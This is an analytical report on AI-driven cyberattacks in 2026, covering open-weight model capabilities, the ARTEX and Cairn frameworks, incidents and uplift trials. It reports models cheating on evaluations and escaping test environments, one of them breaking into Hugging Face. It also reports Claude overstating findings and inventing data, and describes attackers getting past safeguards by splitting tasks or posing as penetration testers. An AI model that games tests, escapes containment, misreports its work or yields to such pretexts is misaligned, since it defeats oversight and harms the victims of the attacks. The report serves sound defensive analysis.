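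Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro in December cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version.

Exploits for well-protected software cost more. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, a small sum for an organised gang.

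These prices are mostly for models that someone else hosts, and an attacker may not want a hosting company to have records of the attack. The largest models are hard to run privately. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory and a cluster of expensive chips. A similarly compressed copy of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, would fit on a small server. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards lagged the best models by a year or less. If the same is true of hacking, criminals could run a model that hacks as well as today's best on a good home computer by late 2027. But Epoch AI measured general ability, and the ability to carry out long attacks may be harder to fit into a small model.

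### When equal scores mislead

A model can match another's score without being equally useful in an attack. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 carried out several multistage attacks when the security company Irregular tested it, but in separate tests it broke the instructions and cheated to get correct answers. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Cheating makes any comparison of scores less certain. It isn't limited to open models, since AISI has found it in all of its cyber evaluations.

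Models can also be good at different parts of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks through several systems. On Irregular's hardest set of tasks, which involved researching vulnerabilities, K3 made progress but had no verified successes. AISI's December test of K3.1 Pro covered only attacks on networks, not exploit development, where K3 had been weakest. Moonshot's own figures suggest a large improvement in exploit development, but they don't establish that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5. The two Doing Life ranges also had planted routes, and nobody was defending any of the three ranges.

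The tests also understate what an attacker could do with open models. AISI says its July setup probably underestimated the models slightly because the testers didn't optimise it for each one. An attacker could optimise the setup for their chosen model and train that model further for a particular kind of attack.

AISI also compared K3.1 Pro with a version of Mythos 5 that had its safeguards switched off. Ordinary criminals can't get that version. The closed model they can use refuses many requests, and its developer may be watching. An open model that is slightly less capable but never refuses may already be the best one available to them.

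### Does restricting access buy time?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release when it announced the model, to give the organisations in Project Glasswing time to find flaws before attackers had anything similar, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026).

Within a month, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Still, OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's users and block dangerous requests. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. That may be because the safeguards worked, because attackers are slow to adopt new tools, or because the danger was smaller than Anthropic believed.

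The head start over models that nobody can monitor mattered more. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 ended it, because that model can also build complete exploits by itself. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, so the head start lasted a little under five months.

Restricting Mythos Preview probably did little to slow Z.ai, which was training its own model. The restriction may have made distillation harder, since fewer people could collect Mythos Preview's answers. Its main effect was to give trusted organisations a five-month head start over most attackers. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but fixing them took longer, and the head start is much less useful if most of the flaws remain when it ends. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, only 75 had patches by 22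 May, according to Aspen Digital.

OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 only two weeks before releasing its weights, which is less time than many organisations take to install a single patch.

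On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon reported a jailbreak, which forced Anthropic to shut off both models. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. CyberScoop notes that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what Amazon's report described. If so, the restriction denied attackers very little, while defenders who relied on the two models lost them with little warning.

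*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 26 June 2026) argued that it was no longer possible to keep AI's hacking ability away from malicious users. This was premature, because GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, got only a third of the way through The Last Ones on average. The claim was much closer to the truth by December, when AISI found that anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5.

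### Chip controls

American export controls on advanced AI chips might lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese companies to train competitive models. Of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide since 2022, about 72% went to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data to build a frontier model.

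The evidence that chip export controls have kept hacking ability from spreading is weak. According to AISI's figures, the lag shrank while the controls were in force, although it might have shrunk faster without them. The controls also haven't blocked every restricted chip, if the White House is right that Moonshot had access to banned Nvidia chips. They mainly affect training. Once a Chinese company has published a model, a criminal can carry out an attack with tens or hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, which can be rented almost anywhere. At best, the controls delay the next model, and they can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

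### The case for open weights

Defenders need capable models too, and they can't always rely on a company to provide one. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, those models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Fable 5's sudden shutdown in June is another reason for a hospital or power company to keep a model that nobody else can switch off.

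AISI lists further benefits of open models. Organisations can run them without sending data to an AI company, and can adapt them to particular jobs. Outside researchers can study them for safety flaws. Z.ai argues that advanced tools should also be available to volunteer developers and small security teams, not just to the partners that a few closed companies choose. Many of these developers and teams maintain software that larger organisations depend on. Aspen Digital adds that restrictions become less effective as open models catch up, because attackers will use the open ones anyway.

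That last argument is strongest for a model that is no better at hacking than those already available. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test where K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so publishing K3.1 Pro may have added little to what attackers could already do. The argument is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level, as GLM-5.3 apparently did at building exploits. A developer can delay such a release to give defenders time to prepare, but it can't take the model back if they need more time.

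## What have attackers already done with AI?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. A year later, state-backed groups and criminals were using freely available software that lets AI agents run much of an intrusion. Most of the attempts in the best-documented cases failed, but enough succeeded that American, British and Canadian agencies issued warnings.

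### The Claude campaign

The group attacked about thirty large organisations in September 2025 and got into only a few, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*. Its operators chose the targets and designed the software that directed Claude, as the security company Salience Cyber explains. They first had to get around Claude's safeguards, and one of their methods was to divide the intrusion into small tasks that each looked harmless (AI Shield Daily, 2026).

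Claude then explored the targets' networks largely on its own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, but this percentage is hard to interpret. The campaign would not have happened without its human operators, but counting actions would make them look almost unnecessary, because mapping a network can take thousands of small actions while choosing whom to spy on takes a single decision.

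Claude also frequently overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made up data, according to Grey Dynamics' *AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage*. Some false results are easy to catch, since a made-up password won't work. But if a model labels a stolen file as important, someone has to read the file to check. The time spent on such checks reduces the benefit of using AI.

Critics doubted the report. AI Shield Daily quotes Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender, who complained of "bold, speculative claims" without evidence that others could verify. Security companies often publish technical traces of an attack, such as the attackers' internet addresses, so that other organisations can search their own records for them, but SOCRadar lists no internet domains for this campaign.

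Anthropic presumably had the best evidence, its records of what the operators asked Claude to do, but outsiders could not check them. Anthropic admitted failures, which makes it less likely that the report was mainly advertising. The report is also easier to believe because several other companies found attackers using AI agents in much the same way in 2026.

Anthropic responded by expanding its systems for detecting misuse early and sharing information with the affected organisations, according to AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*.

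### From drafting emails to running an attack

Attackers also use AI in much more modest ways, the simplest being to get advice and draft text. Microsoft has seen them use it to write and translate phishing messages and to summarise stolen data. North Korea's remote IT workers use it to invent identities and keep up the deception once hired. AI companies have been dealing with misuse for years. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) already set out how the company would close the accounts of state hackers and criminals it caught using its AI services, and warn other AI providers.

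At the next level, AI helps make the attackers' tools, but a person still decides where and when to use them. AI may write or fix malware, or help develop an exploit. In June 2026, Google told Congress about a zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI's help.

At the highest level, AI agents carry out the intrusion and choose each step based on the result of the last, as in the Claude campaign. Criminals have been moving in the same direction. In August 2026, researchers at Cisco Talos described a group that attacks government, media, technology and gaming organisations for money. According to ReversingLabs, the researchers thought the group was moving from having AI write simple scripts to letting it coordinate parts of the attack.

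CrowdStrike, another security company, found four previously unreported groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models in attacks between May and August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). The groups often got around the models' safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. This claim is hard to check because security testers are hired to do what a criminal would do, and the model can't confirm that a contract exists.

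### ARTEX

ARTEX, the most widely reported framework of 2026, was built to automate penetration tests, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the attack with little further help, from studying the target to copying its data.

The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) gives most of the history. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, after reports of misuse. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes a statement in which he said he had designed it for learning and authorised tests, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with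 it.

The withdrawal achieved little, because other people had already copied the code. Modified versions still circulate, and at least one Chinese company sells access to one. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Security researchers and legitimate testers run some of the panels, so the count includes more than attackers. It also misses panels behind a firewall, which an internet scan can't find.

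ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users have to connect one. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. On installations that attackers controlled, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common by far. The FBI says they were popular because they balanced ability and price well and showed no reluctance when the user described the attack as a penetration test.

Many attackers, then, are content with a cheap model that does what they ask, so the attacks of autumn 2026 are poor evidence of what the strongest models could do in the same software. Investigators are also most likely to see installations that somebody failed to protect, and more careful attackers may use different models.

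Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that had used the ARTEX framework by late November. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon work for the Chinese state, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean, and Microsoft considers Storm-0940 aligned with the Chinese state. The sixth is Storm-3358. Salt Typhoon is the best known because US agencies blame it for breaching at least nine telecoms companies in 2024 (Greig, 2026, in *Microsoft*). Microsoft says the groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords and websites.

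Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal the digital keys that give customers access to paid AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. Attackers who don't pay for the model can afford many failed attempts.

### The South Korean banks and ConnectWise

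Criminals used ARTEX to attack South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people, according to the FBI. Bot Mutiny reports that the attacker in these cases was a Chinese speaker who also used Claude agents. Researchers learned this from the agents' session histories, which the attacker had left in open folders on the internet. Attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, and the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the incidents.

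The ConnectWise attack in October affected more organisations. ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, which requires extensive access to their accounts. Someone who takes over that access can reach many customers through one supplier, in what is known as a supply chain attack.

Storm-0940 first tried a much cruder method, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. In the four days up to 14 October, it tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and the group did not get in. Greig reports that nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, which means the attackers' software kept guessing after the system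 had stopped accepting guesses for those accounts.

The next day, the group used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to attack ConnectWise's customers. The AI agents got past the sign-in on some customers' systems, explored them, and changed credentials and administrator roles so that the attackers could return later. ConnectWise shut down services on 17 October and began restoring them four days later. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised.

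The number 2,250, which often appears in accounts of this attack, counts targets rather than victims. The FBI first wrote that the compromise had "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (a tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service). In the later version, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. Many attempted sign-ins fail, so the attackers may have entered far fewer than 2,250.

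The attack was still fast where it worked. In several cases in Storm-0940's wider campaign against hundreds of organisations, the group went from choosing a target to having privileged access in less than three hours. An attack that starts at midnight could reach that point before anyone comes to work. The FBI gives the same figure, but it is probably repeating Microsoft, because its footnotes cite the same source for this as for the ConnectWise case. Canadian officials report similar times in incidents they handled. These were the quick successes, and Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed.

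Stolen access made the difference between 14 and 15 October. Guessing 2,900 times a minute was useless against accounts that locked automatically, but once the group had working credentials, the agents could use them against many customers before ConnectWise reacted.

### Cairn and an apparent zero-day

The most detailed record of an AI-run attack comes from a server that Amazon's analysts found by chance on 10 September 2026. The server was running Cairn, another open-source framework, and its operator had left it unprotected, so the analysts could read both the operator's instructions and what the agents had done. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and asked them to get control of the machines, leaving the agents to choose the steps themselves.

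Much of what the agents tried over about 48 hours failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt in which they took 148 actions over 16 hours without success. In another, they spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of user names and passwords. They had collected about 80 real names from staff directories, laboratory websites and academic papers, but none of the passwords worked.

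The agents succeeded against an open-source program that applies AI to medical images. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, identifies it as MONAI Label. Bot Mutiny reports that the agents took about 11 minutes to go from exploring how the program accepts requests to writing files on the server. In a later session, they used the same flaw to take full control.

Amazon has high confidence that this was a zero-day, because it found no fix, no warning and no earlier mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. Very likely nobody had published the flaw, though somebody may have known of it privately. The program's maintainers have since fixed it. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China. It bases this on the language of the instructions, the time zone of the scripts and the choice of targets, and names no group or government.

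The operator did step in at one point. A second university ran the same software, and Amazon infers that the operator used the new flaw to break in there. The operator then gave the agents a route into that university's network and told them to attack its other machines.

The criminals whose zero-day Google described in June had prepared it for later use. In Amazon's case, the agents apparently found the flaw during the attack and used it within minutes. This change is worrying, but the flaw was in specialised research software, which gets much less testing than a web browser or an operating system. The case therefore doesn't show that Cairn could do the same to a well-tested product.

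Attackers have also used Cairn in intrusions at American aerospace companies, according to Google, and the security company Gambit found a criminal group using it against online retailers. Eyal Sela, who wrote Gambit's study, thinks Cairn matters more than ARTEX because it is a general problem-solver with no built-in structure for hacking. He expects this to make it less predictable.

### The alerts of November and December

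On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks in the United States. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

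Five days later, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". It reports that the current campaigns had begun by October and that their targets include law enforcement. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the notice extends the November warning from one tool to the whole class of such tools.

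Neither agency says how many incidents occurred or describes a specific American government victim, and the FBI announced no arrests with its notice. Without these details, it is hard to judge how serious the incidents were, because an agency might count both a stolen database and an intruder whom staff removed within the hour as incidents.

According to CISA, AI tools let attackers go faster, hit more organisations and try more ways into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft likewise reports that ARTEX uses common penetration testing tools and introduces no new techniques. The Cairn zero-day looks like an exception to CISA's statement about vulnerabilities, although the flaw was of a familiar type.

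Familiar techniques can still cause new problems if attackers apply them more widely. Most organisations protect their main systems best and neglect others, such as a supplier portal or an old service that a few employees still use. This was reasonable when attackers had limited time and concentrated on the obvious targets. It is much riskier when an agent can check every neglected system overnight. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding and exploiting these systems.

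ARTEX is also easy to notice. Greig reports that by default it does nothing to hide its activity, and it sends large amounts of unusual traffic from a single source. That should help defenders if somebody sees the alert in time to act on it. It also makes ARTEX a strange choice for long-term spying in its ordinary form.

### How can anyone tell that AI was involved?

The victim of an attack usually sees only its effects, such as requests to a server or a new administrator account. A request does not show whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent wrote it.

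Investigators therefore look at behaviour. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords as typical of AI agents. An agent needs only seconds to read an error message and try something else, which might take a person minutes. Microsoft also considers behaviour the most reliable sign of ARTEX, because attackers can easily change its other traces. The FBI describes some differences between ARTEX and other AI-driven activity but admits that the two look similar.

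Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used AI. Hackers have used scripts to guess passwords at high speed for decades, and a script can send 2,900 sign-in requests a minute without AI. A better sign is that the attacker adapts each request based on why the last one failed, though a skilled person with good scripts could produce something similar.

Microsoft describes the ConnectWise attack as one in which AI agents played a large part. The security company Huntress had its own data from the attack, and Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* calls that data consistent with Microsoft's account. But it summarizes what Huntress saw as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which gives the impression that AI mattered much less. Both descriptions could be right, since AI agents run scripts and people direct AI agents.

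The evidence is much better when investigators can see the attackers' side of an operation. Anthropic could in 2025 because the attackers used its model. Amazon could because an operator left a server open, and so could the researchers in the South Korean case. A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would leave only the behavioural signs. Such groups are probably underrepresented among the known cases, while some attacks that people now blame on AI may have used only ordinary scripts.

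An attack that used AI may also have been possible without it. If a group that would have broken in anyway uses ARTEX to do it in an afternoon, AI was involved in the breach but did not cause it. Working out what AI added requires knowing whether, without it, the group would have chosen the same victim and succeeded, and how long the attack would have taken.

### Has AI increased the number of breaches?

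Companies that help victims after a break-in told Reuters on 30 November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year, Greig reports. In October, Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote of a continuing "wave of AI-driven cyberattacks", according to Kapko. The autumn rise in breaches is consistent with a link to ARTEX, which appeared in July and which attackers were using by August.

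However, the reported increase isn't divided into attacks with and without AI, so it can't show how much of the rise is due to AI. Suppose a company handled 100 breaches in November 2025 and 150 in November 2026, and found AI agents in 60 of the 150. If 40 of those 60 would have happened without AI, then AI accounts for only 20 of the 50 additional breaches, and the remaining 30 have other causes.

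Several other factors could explain the increase. In Verizon's data, organisations were already taking longer to patch known flaws and had more of them to patch. A single attack on a supplier can produce many victims at once, which makes one month look much worse than another. News coverage may also have led organisations to search for intruders they would otherwise have missed, or to call in outside help for breaches they would once have handled themselves. One month is a short period, and the companies that spoke to Reuters may not be typical.

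Skinner notes that officials attributed most of November's big technology outages to technical faults rather than attacks, although the US Agriculture Department did report a security incident. Other government breaches in the same weeks may have involved AI, and press reports linked ARTEX to some at American intelligence agencies. But the timing of these breaches doesn't prove they were part of the wave of AI attacks.

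An increase of 30% to 100% would be very large for a single year, and AI probably contributed to it. The evidence isn't good enough to say whether AI caused a tenth of the increase or most of it.

### Why a low success rate can be enough

These tools often fail. The Claude campaign got into only a few of about thirty targets, most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, and Cairn's agents spent many hours on machines they never entered. But an attacker cares about the number of successes, which depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

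Suppose a small team of skilled hackers can attack 20 organisations a month and gets into 20% of them. The team then hands the work to AI agents, which succeed only 2% of the time but can attack 500 organisations a month.

| | Skilled team | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per month | 20 | 500 |
| Success rate | 20% | 2% |
| Break-ins | 4 | 10 |
| Failed attempts | 16 | 490 |

The agents are a tenth as likely as the team to succeed against any one target, yet they break into ten targets while the team breaks into four. They would match the team even with a success rate of 0.8%. If one of the ten victims is a supplier like ConnectWise, the attackers may also gain a way into its customers' systems.

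The number of targets also matters for organisations that attackers used to ignore. Under the old arrangement, attackers would have left 480 of 500 targets alone, however weak their security was. Each of those 480 now faces a 2% chance of a break-in every month, or about 22% over a year if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22).

In the example, attackers can make use of every break-in, which may not be true in practice. Somebody still has to decide which stolen data is worth selling, negotiate with victims and collect the money. A small team could break into ten networks but have time to exploit only five. The 490 failures also carry a risk for the attackers, because each one may alert a defender, who can warn others and help investigators identify the attackers' servers.

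Scale is also more useful to criminals who will take money from anyone than to spies with one particular target. Those spies may still benefit from agents that try more ways into the target or break into one of its suppliers first. In all the well-documented cases so far, people chose the targets, and the agents mainly let them choose many more.

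## Would AI let rogue states and terrorists mount attacks that were beyond them?

Most of the spies and criminals behind the best-known AI-run attacks could already hack without AI. The agencies also worry about attackers who lacked the skills to hack, or had too few skilled people to do much of it. Trials suggest that AI lets beginners and moderately skilled hackers do considerably more. There is much less evidence that it lets anyone do more than the best hackers already could. Terrorists have also had reasons other than lack of skill for preferring knives and bombs.

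### Floor and ceiling

AI can increase an attacker's abilities, an effect called uplift, in two ways. It raises the floor when it lets a beginner carry out a routine attack, such as breaking into a server that nobody has patched for a year. It raises the ceiling when it lets experts do something that no expert could do before.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates uplift, where AI helps a person attack, from autonomy, where AI attacks alone. This distinction matters less with agents, because a beginner who types one sentence and leaves an agent to work can do roughly whatever the agent can.

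A terrorist cell without hackers could mount cyberattacks only if AI raised what unskilled people can do. To kill people by tampering with machinery, it would need about the same capability as a major state's cyber service. North Korea and Iran already have experts, so AI that helps novices would mostly give them more usable staff. They would gain new kinds of attack only if AI extended what experts can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a point about biological weapons that probably holds for hacking too. States may gain less than weaker groups in relative terms, but a small gain can matter more in their hands because they have the specialists and equipment to use it.

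### Trials with and without AI

The best test of what chatbots did for novices is a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The tasks included three complete chains of attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI.

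Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but AI may still have helped. If the trial compared two groups of about 40 novices, chance alone could easily produce a gap of around 20 points, so a real gain of 18 points would be hard to detect. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, although this difference was not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave people enough basic skill, or enough encouragement, to keep going.

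Safeguards also slowed the participants who had AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Someone using an open-weight model would probably lose less time to refusals.

The trial's results were out of date almost as soon as it ended. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had up to eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the hardest challenges. The instructions given to Claude Code contained no real hacking knowledge, and the people supervising it only had to deal with programs that had got stuck.

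This test evaluated agents and did not repeat the comparison of people with and without them. Nobody was defending the systems, and in one case a model built on another model's progress. Even so, the researchers contributed so little that a beginner who managed to install the software would probably not do much worse.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people working with an agent. The researchers paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing, then randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open-weight model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had a public part and several internal ones. Experts scored each weakness that a participant demonstrated, from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a system. The researchers also let the agent work alone once.

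| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Best individual score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got results inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against forbidden systems, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The agent alone scored above the average for people with AI, so on this measure the typical person added nothing to it. People mattered more for getting deeper into the network. The agent failed to do that, but a single run is weak evidence that it couldn't.

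The best score came from somebody working without AI. The people without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, 11 of them serious. AI seems to have raised the lowest level of performance without raising the highest, at least with a cheap model.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts tried to work out what two finished programs did without seeing their source code, each using AI on one program. AI roughly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained very little, and the AI's invented answers sometimes misled them when they looked for vulnerabilities. The researchers recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, so newer models might well help experts more.

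Competition results are weaker evidence because the teams chose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human teams in a 72-hour contest. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human teams, and the advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. The teams that set up an agent may already have been keener or more skilled.

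None of these studies gave a frontier model to expert state hackers, tested people against a defended network or included industrial machinery. The case that AI lets experts do things they couldn't do before therefore rests on tests by the models' makers and AISI, in which models have, for example, found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Those results make the claim plausible, but nobody has measured how much more experts can do with the best models.

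### North Korea

North Korea hacks mainly for money. Gabbard (2026), presenting the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate in March, said its cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. Part of the money goes to its weapons programmes. She called its cyber programme "sophisticated and agile". The programme was dangerous well before AI. The US government blames North Korea for the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

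A country with these abilities already knows how to break into a network but is short of people, and AI can make less able people useful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), citing Anthropic, describes North Koreans with minimal coding ability who use AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Each job brings in a salary and may also give legitimate access to systems that a hacker would otherwise have to break into. North Korean groups have also adopted ARTEX, which could free their best people for the hardest targets.

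AI is likely to help North Korea steal more, from more victims. Whether it also leads to a different kind of attack depends on what the government wants. The regime relies partly on stolen cryptocurrency, so it needs exchanges to keep working and buyers to keep trusting the coins, and it has little reason to wreck the financial system. That could change in a war, and the regime could then commit sabotage with the tools and access that AI had helped it build up for theft.

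### Iran

Iran has been more willing to use cyberattacks to punish its enemies. Besides the Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco, US prosecutors have accused Iranians working for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guard of repeatedly knocking American banks' websites offline between 2011 and 2013. These attacks cost the victims money and caused much annoyance, but they needed less skill than a theft from a central bank.

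Iran's situation in 2026 gives it more reason to launch cyberattacks but fewer means to carry them out. Gabbard told the Senate that the regime appeared intact but "largely degraded" by Operation Epic Fury, the American-led military campaign then under way. She said the campaign had destroyed its ability to project power in the region and left it with limited options. Losing missiles may make cyberattacks relatively more attractive. But a government at war may also lose the people, electricity and internet connections that its hackers depend on. An AI agent can make up for some lost specialists if someone is still there to run it.

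There is little public evidence of how far Iran has gone in using AI for cyberattacks. Microsoft's 2024 account of state hackers using AI included a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard that had asked for help with phishing, fixing code and avoiding detection. None of the six groups that Microsoft named as ARTEX users in November 2026 was Iranian. That may reflect Iran's circumstances, or only what Microsoft happened to see.

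Iran also blurs the line between rogue states and terrorists. The EU formally designated the Revolutionary Guard a terrorist organisation on 19 February 2026, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). By that definition, a terrorist organisation has long had a state's resources for hacking, though the more common worry is about groups that lack them.

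### What terrorists have done in cyberspace

Whether cyberterrorism has ever happened depends on the definition. Some writers count any use of the internet by terrorists, even buying plane tickets. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning uses a narrower definition, which requires an attack on computers or data, or the threat of one, to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. Maura Conway, who studies terrorists' use of the internet, wrote in 2018 that nothing had yet met Denning's definition.

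The attempts Conway describes in *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?* were modest. In 1997 an offshoot of the Tamil Tigers flooded Sri Lankan embassies with email for two weeks. In early 2015 Islamic State (IS) or its supporters took over the Twitter accounts of *Newsweek* and the US military's Central Command. Conway says this work was led by Junaid Hussain, a Briton who had already been to prison for hacking that put Tony Blair's contact details online. A terrorist group can evidently recruit fairly skilled hackers, but IS had trouble keeping them. A drone strike killed Hussain in Syria in August 2015, and another killed his successor that December.

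More recent assessments describe little change. Gabbard said that Islamist groups, after setbacks to their ability to mount large attacks, had shifted towards propaganda meant to inspire people in the West. Europol counted 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings and 7 arson attacks. None was listed as a cyberattack, though four had no stated method. Terrorists used AI mostly to make propaganda and recruit, and sometimes for early research on an attack.

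Europol also describes a network with a more worrying mix of skills, called The Com. It is a loose collection of online groups, often without any clear ideology. One branch carries out ransomware and other cyberattacks, while another commits arson, stabbings and murders. Canada and the UK have designated groups linked to the network as terrorist organisations. Some members want to bring down the existing social order, and they would not need AI to introduce them to hacking because the network already includes hackers.

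### Are bombs still the better choice?

Conway was for years the best-known sceptic about cyberterrorism. Her 2011 column in Communications of the ACM, *Against Cyberterrorism*, argued that terrorists lacked the skill, that cyberattacks produce no spectacular pictures and that the public might mistake one for an accident. *Reality Check* (Conway, 2014) added that cyberattacks cost far more than car bombs and destroy things less easily. Her 2018 chapter argued the other side, calling cyberterrorism a real and growing threat, partly because so many more devices were online. AI affects some of her original reasons much more than others.

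AI most weakens the argument that terrorists lack the skills for cyberattacks. Conway cited a study of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, of whom only eight were known to have trained in computing. This count can miss people such as Hussain, who had belonged to a hacking group, but the shortage was probably real. An AI agent that needs only a goal in ordinary language would largely make up for it in routine break-ins.

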